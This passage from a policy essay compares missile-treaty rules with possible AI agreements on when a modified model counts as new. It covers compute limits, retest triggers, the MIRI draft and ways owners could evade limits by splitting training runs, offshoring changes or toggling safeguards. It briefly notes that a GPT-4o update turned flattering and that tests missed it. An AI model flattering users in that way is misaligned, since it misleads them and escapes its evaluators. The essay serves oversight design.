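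The parties then have to decide whether version 2 becomes the next baseline. If the rule requires retesting, it should, because inspectors now have current results for version 2. Version 3 is 25 percent above version 2 and doesn't need a test, but version 4 is 56 percent above version 2 and needs one. The company therefore runs the full tests on every second version. If the rule is a ban, version 2 is illegal, so the original has to remain the baseline.

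Comparing each version with a fixed original works badly when a new model qualifies for an allowance. An owner could train a model 30 percent further, record that as a minor change, then add another four percent and claim a new model. Russia had much the same option with the RS-24. To qualify for an allowance, an AI agreement could require a model to differ enough from every earlier version, including those the owner recorded as minor changes. None of the four versions in the table would qualify under that rule.

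SALT II also let Moscow defend the SS-25 by comparing it with the SS-13, whether or not the newer missile descended from it. Under a similar rule for AI, an owner could probably find an old model that resembles almost any new one, because companies have released so many. An agreement could avoid this weakness by requiring comparison with the new model's actual ancestor, which inspectors can often identify from the weights. A distilled model may share no weights with its teacher, so its owner would have to declare the teacher.

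The running total also has to follow the model when it changes hands. Otherwise, a company could make two of the four modifications and leave the other two to a partner abroad, whose count would start at zero. SALT II had a general clause in which each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". A similar clause in an AI agreement would help in a dispute, but a compute record that goes with the weights would make disputes less likely.

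### What to measure

Each measurement can go wrong in two directions, depending on whether the owner wants the model to look new or old.

| Measurement | How to exaggerate a change | How to hide a change |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | Run training that achieves nothing | Split the training or move it to another site |
| Architecture | Add a layer that passes signals through unchanged | Keep the layout and retrain the weights |
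| Capability | Test the new version with better software | Test the new version with worse software |
| Tools and safeguards | Add a trivial tool | Remove safeguards for selected customers only |

Total compute roughly indicates how capable a model might be, so it suits a rule that applies extra duties above a certain amount. Added compute is a better guide to how much the model differs from its predecessor. An owner who has to report both can't easily understate one without contradicting the other.

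START I's definition of launch-weight is a useful precedent for measuring capability. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this was the maximum weight that missiles of a type had demonstrated in flight tests, not the weight of an average missile. An AI agreement could likewise record the best score a model has achieved with any harness. Otherwise, a change of harness like GPT-6 Astra's would look like an improvement in the model.

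Tools and safeguards are more like the weapons on a bomber than the dimensions of a missile. START I sorted heavy bombers into categories by the weapons they were equipped to carry, so two bombers of the same design could come under different rules. The owner had to distinguish them by a difference in function and, if inspectors could not see that difference from outside, add an external one too. By the same logic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights but different safeguards, would be one model in two categories.

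Soviet negotiators feared that the United States would exempt advanced bombers such as the B-2 from the main limits by declaring them non-nuclear. START I therefore allowed conversion to the non-nuclear category only for types that had first entered a base more than ten years earlier. AI negotiators might similarly decide that safeguards should not qualify the most capable models for looser rules, since an owner can switch safeguards off far faster than an air force can refit a bomber.

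A large difference in any one measurement should be enough to require a retest. An owner who wants to avoid testing would then have to hide every kind of change. The s1 fine-tuning would have stayed under any reasonable compute limit, but it clearly raised the model's mathematics scores.

Negotiators should require two differences together before a model qualifies for an allowance, because an owner can easily produce either one alone. START I paired an increase in throw-weight with a change in first-stage length. The AI equivalent would be a clear gain in capability and substantial added compute, both measured against the same earlier model. With only one of these requirements, an owner could qualify by adding compute that achieved nothing or by improving only the software around the model. A stricter rule would give the allowance only to models trained from scratch.

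### Variants, freezes, records and disputes

An AI agreement could include a middle class of models, like START I's variants. An owner might not have to report changes that used up to five percent of the original compute. Changes between five percent and a third would make the model a variant, which the owner would have to declare, and larger changes would require repeating the full tests. In the earlier example, version 1 would be a variant, so the other government would know about it before version 2 crossed the limit. The declaration should include enough data to be useful, as declarations of variants did under START I.

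A model also changes between its tests and its release, so without a fixed reference version, a company could test a cautious model and release a less cautious one a week later. SALT II dealt with the same problem by fixing a new missile's measurements before deployment. An AI agreement could fix the reference version when the final tests begin. The developer would give inspectors a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, and any later training would be measured from that version.

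The freeze needs a deadline. Otherwise, a company could call a model experimental while thousands of its employees used it every day, much as Russia continued to treat the RS-24 as a prototype until START I expired. The agreement could require the final tests within a fixed number of months after the first internal use.

An agreement that ended when certain conditions were met, rather than on a fixed date, would also give owners less reason to wait. The draft by Scher and colleagues works this way. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear which conditions should lead governments to relax such limits.

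The two governments would also need a shared database. For each model, it could list the ancestor, the hash, the architecture, the added and total compute, the best test scores, and the available tools and safeguards. SALT II's commission could receive extra information only "on a voluntary basis", and the Soviet Union never volunteered the SS-13's throw-weight. Requiring both sides to declare these values before any dispute begins would be much more useful, because neither side would yet know which figure would help its case.

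The rule should state how to treat a model while governments dispute whether it is new, since some disputes will still arise. START I let the owner's throw-weight figure stand during a dispute. If an AI agreement requires new models to be retested, it would be safer to treat a disputed model as new until the dispute ends, because the owner loses only the time the tests take. A rival could abuse this by challenging every release, so each government should have a limited number of challenges. Scher and colleagues set a similar limit of 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country.

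### Three rules and one model family

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. The original model has 200 billion parameters, used 10²⁵ FLOP in training, and scores 40 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability. Its owner considers six separate changes. Three governments propose different rules for deciding which of the results would be new:

- **SALT-style:** a model is new if the parameter count or total compute differs by more than five percent.
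- **START-style:** a model is new if either figure differs by at least ten percent, or if the test score rises by at least 21 percent and compute changes by at least five percent. A smaller difference of more than three percent in parameters or compute makes it a variant.
- **Behaviour-based:** a model is new if the test score changes by more than ten points.

The missile percentages serve only as an illustration, since no experiment supports them for AI.

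| Change | Compute | Parameters | Hacking score | SALT-style | START-style | Behaviour-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning on hacking | +0.001% | Same | 58 | Existing | Existing | New |
| Routine update | +8% | Same | 42 | New | Variant | Existing |
| Intensive training on hacking | +8% | Same | 52 | New | New | New |
| Long training on law | +40% | Same | 41 | New | New | Existing |
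| Removal of some parameters | Same | −12% | 38 | New | New | Existing |
| Better harness | Same | Same | 65 | Existing | Existing | New |

All three rules give the same result only for the intensive training. The SALT-style and START-style rules differ only on the routine update, but that difference would matter a great deal under a ban, because the SALT-style rule would forbid an ordinary improvement that barely affects hacking ability, while the START-style rule would put it on record.

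The smaller model shows a problem with applying START I's criteria to AI. Removing 12 percent of a model's parameters is much easier than making a missile 12 percent shorter, which takes serious engineering. If owners received an allowance for new models, they would shrink existing ones to get it. A rule for allowances should therefore not count reductions in size, much as START I did not count reductions in throw-weight.

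The behaviour-based rule ignores the legal training because it tests only for hacking. That is reasonable if the agreement is meant to prevent cyberattacks, but lawyers who use the model may find it greatly changed. Whether the switch to a better harness creates a new system under this rule depends on how officials tested the original. If they had already used the better harness, the original would have scored 65 and the owner's switch would not have changed the score.

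A combination of these options is probably best for a duty to retest. For example, the rule could require new tests if a model's score changes by more than ten points or if its owner has added more than a third to its compute. This would cover the brief fine-tuning, both long training runs with large effects or large budgets, and the harness, but not the routine update or the smaller model.

Officials can't know whether the score has changed without testing the model, but they could use a short, cheap test to decide whether the full set of tests is necessary. The short test would miss some changes, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update, so the compute limit would still be useful as a backstop.

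### Limits on post-training in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Any run above 10²² would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. All training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect would count as post-training, and that cutoff date would be fixed, like SALT II's baseline date.

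By one estimate, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but governments could stop anyone from modifying them on a large scale.

The post-training limit is 10²³ FLOP for every model. That is a third of the compute used to train GPT-3, but only 2.5 percent of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1. Cursor's training for Composer 2 would almost certainly have exceeded the limit. Cursor says it used three times as much compute as the base model, so it would have passed 10²³ FLOP even if the base model had taken only 4 × 10²², far less than GPT-3. The s1 fine-tuning used at most a four-hundredth of the amount that requires approval.

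The draft applies its limits to each run, and neither its definitions nor its article on training adds up successive runs. Eleven runs of 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would exceed 10²³ in total, but each would be too small to need approval. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. By its estimate, 16 of these chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so the series would take about eleven weeks. The draft's restriction on research into training methods designed to evade its thresholds might cover such a series, but a cumulative limit for each model would be clearer.

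The draft has no test for whether a model is new, but the gap between its two limits makes the distinction matter. With approval, a developer could use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model from scratch, but using the same amount to train an old model further would be illegal. Developers would therefore have a reason to present post-training as pre-training, and inspectors would have to check whether the starting weights were random.

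Some cases would be hard to classify even with full access. If a developer enlarges an old model, some of the resulting model's parameters are already trained and the rest start as random numbers. The draft defines pre-training as the run that "initially" adjusts a model's parameters, which fits only the second group. A developer could also train a model with random starting parameters on an old model's answers. This looks like pre-training under the draft, although the coalition could prohibit it by leaving it off the list of approved techniques.

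Developers would have to show inspectors the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The coalition's technical body would approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and developers would report any they made. This resembles START I's variants, except that approval comes before the change. The body could also test the finished models and use the results to revise the limits. Scher and colleagues cite START I's exchange of telemetry as a precedent for this testing. In an emergency, the head of the body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's governing council approved it.

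A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that did not settle the complaint, it could go to the council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, so a finding against either country would apparently need that country's vote. In this respect, the council would have little more power over its two leading members than the missile commissions had over Washington and Moscow.

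Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026. An earlier draft from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also took the direct approach. Its main provision banned developing AI systems above a compute limit.

### Do models change too often for such rules?

Missile treaties dealt with a few slow projects. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM in about six and a half years. A company that updates its model every month would release 78 versions in that time. After Russia declared the Topol-M a variant, it took a year to reach the agreement that added the missile's dimensions to the inspectors' list, whereas fine-tuning the AI model s1 took 26 minutes. Governments could not keep up if they had to negotiate over every change to a model.

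Most changes would not reach the limits that require a full set of tests. Suppose a company's monthly updates each add three percent to the compute used so far. The total increase passes the one-third limit in the tenth month, so the company runs one full set of tests in that time instead of ten. The company can calculate the increase itself, and inspectors can check its records later.

Governments could also require tests at fixed intervals, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did with its six-month limit. This would avoid arguments about whether a model is new. But a dangerous change made the day after a test might go unexamined for almost six months, so regular tests work best alongside limits on compute and behaviour.

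Neither method deals with the many people who can modify a model once its weights are public, and no government could classify all their versions. The best time to examine such a model is before its release, and the tests should include the cheap modifications that others are likely to try. If brief fine-tuning makes the model dangerous, the developer will at least find out while it still controls the weights.

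The main alternative to a new-system rule is to limit capabilities or compute directly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the institute would ideally limit capabilities, but that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. The institute therefore limits compute instead, which developers can estimate in advance.

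MIRI concedes that compute is only a rough guide to capability, especially in post-training. A compute limit also weakens as methods improve, a problem the law firm Cravath raises about compute thresholds in general. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²³ FLOP would achieve as much after two years as 9 × 10²³ FLOP did at the start.

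MIRI proposes setting the limits well below the compute used for today's leading models and restricting research into better training methods. Restricting research is a large sacrifice for the sake of a stable limit. A duty to retest modified models would not require it, but a dangerous model might already exist by the time testing begins. Someone who believes that a single such model could end human life therefore has much more reason to accept the restrictions than someone mainly worried about hacking or fraud, where governments can respond after the first harm.

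Even direct limits require some definition of a new model. A ban on models above a certain capability applies to both old and new ones, but officials still have to decide when a model has changed so much that its old test results no longer apply. To enforce a limit on further training, they have to know which earlier training runs belong to the same model.

SALT II prohibited any ICBM, old or new, with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest already in service, and it separately restricted new types. The SS-25 was far below those weight limits, so the United States had to rely on the restrictions on new types to challenge it.
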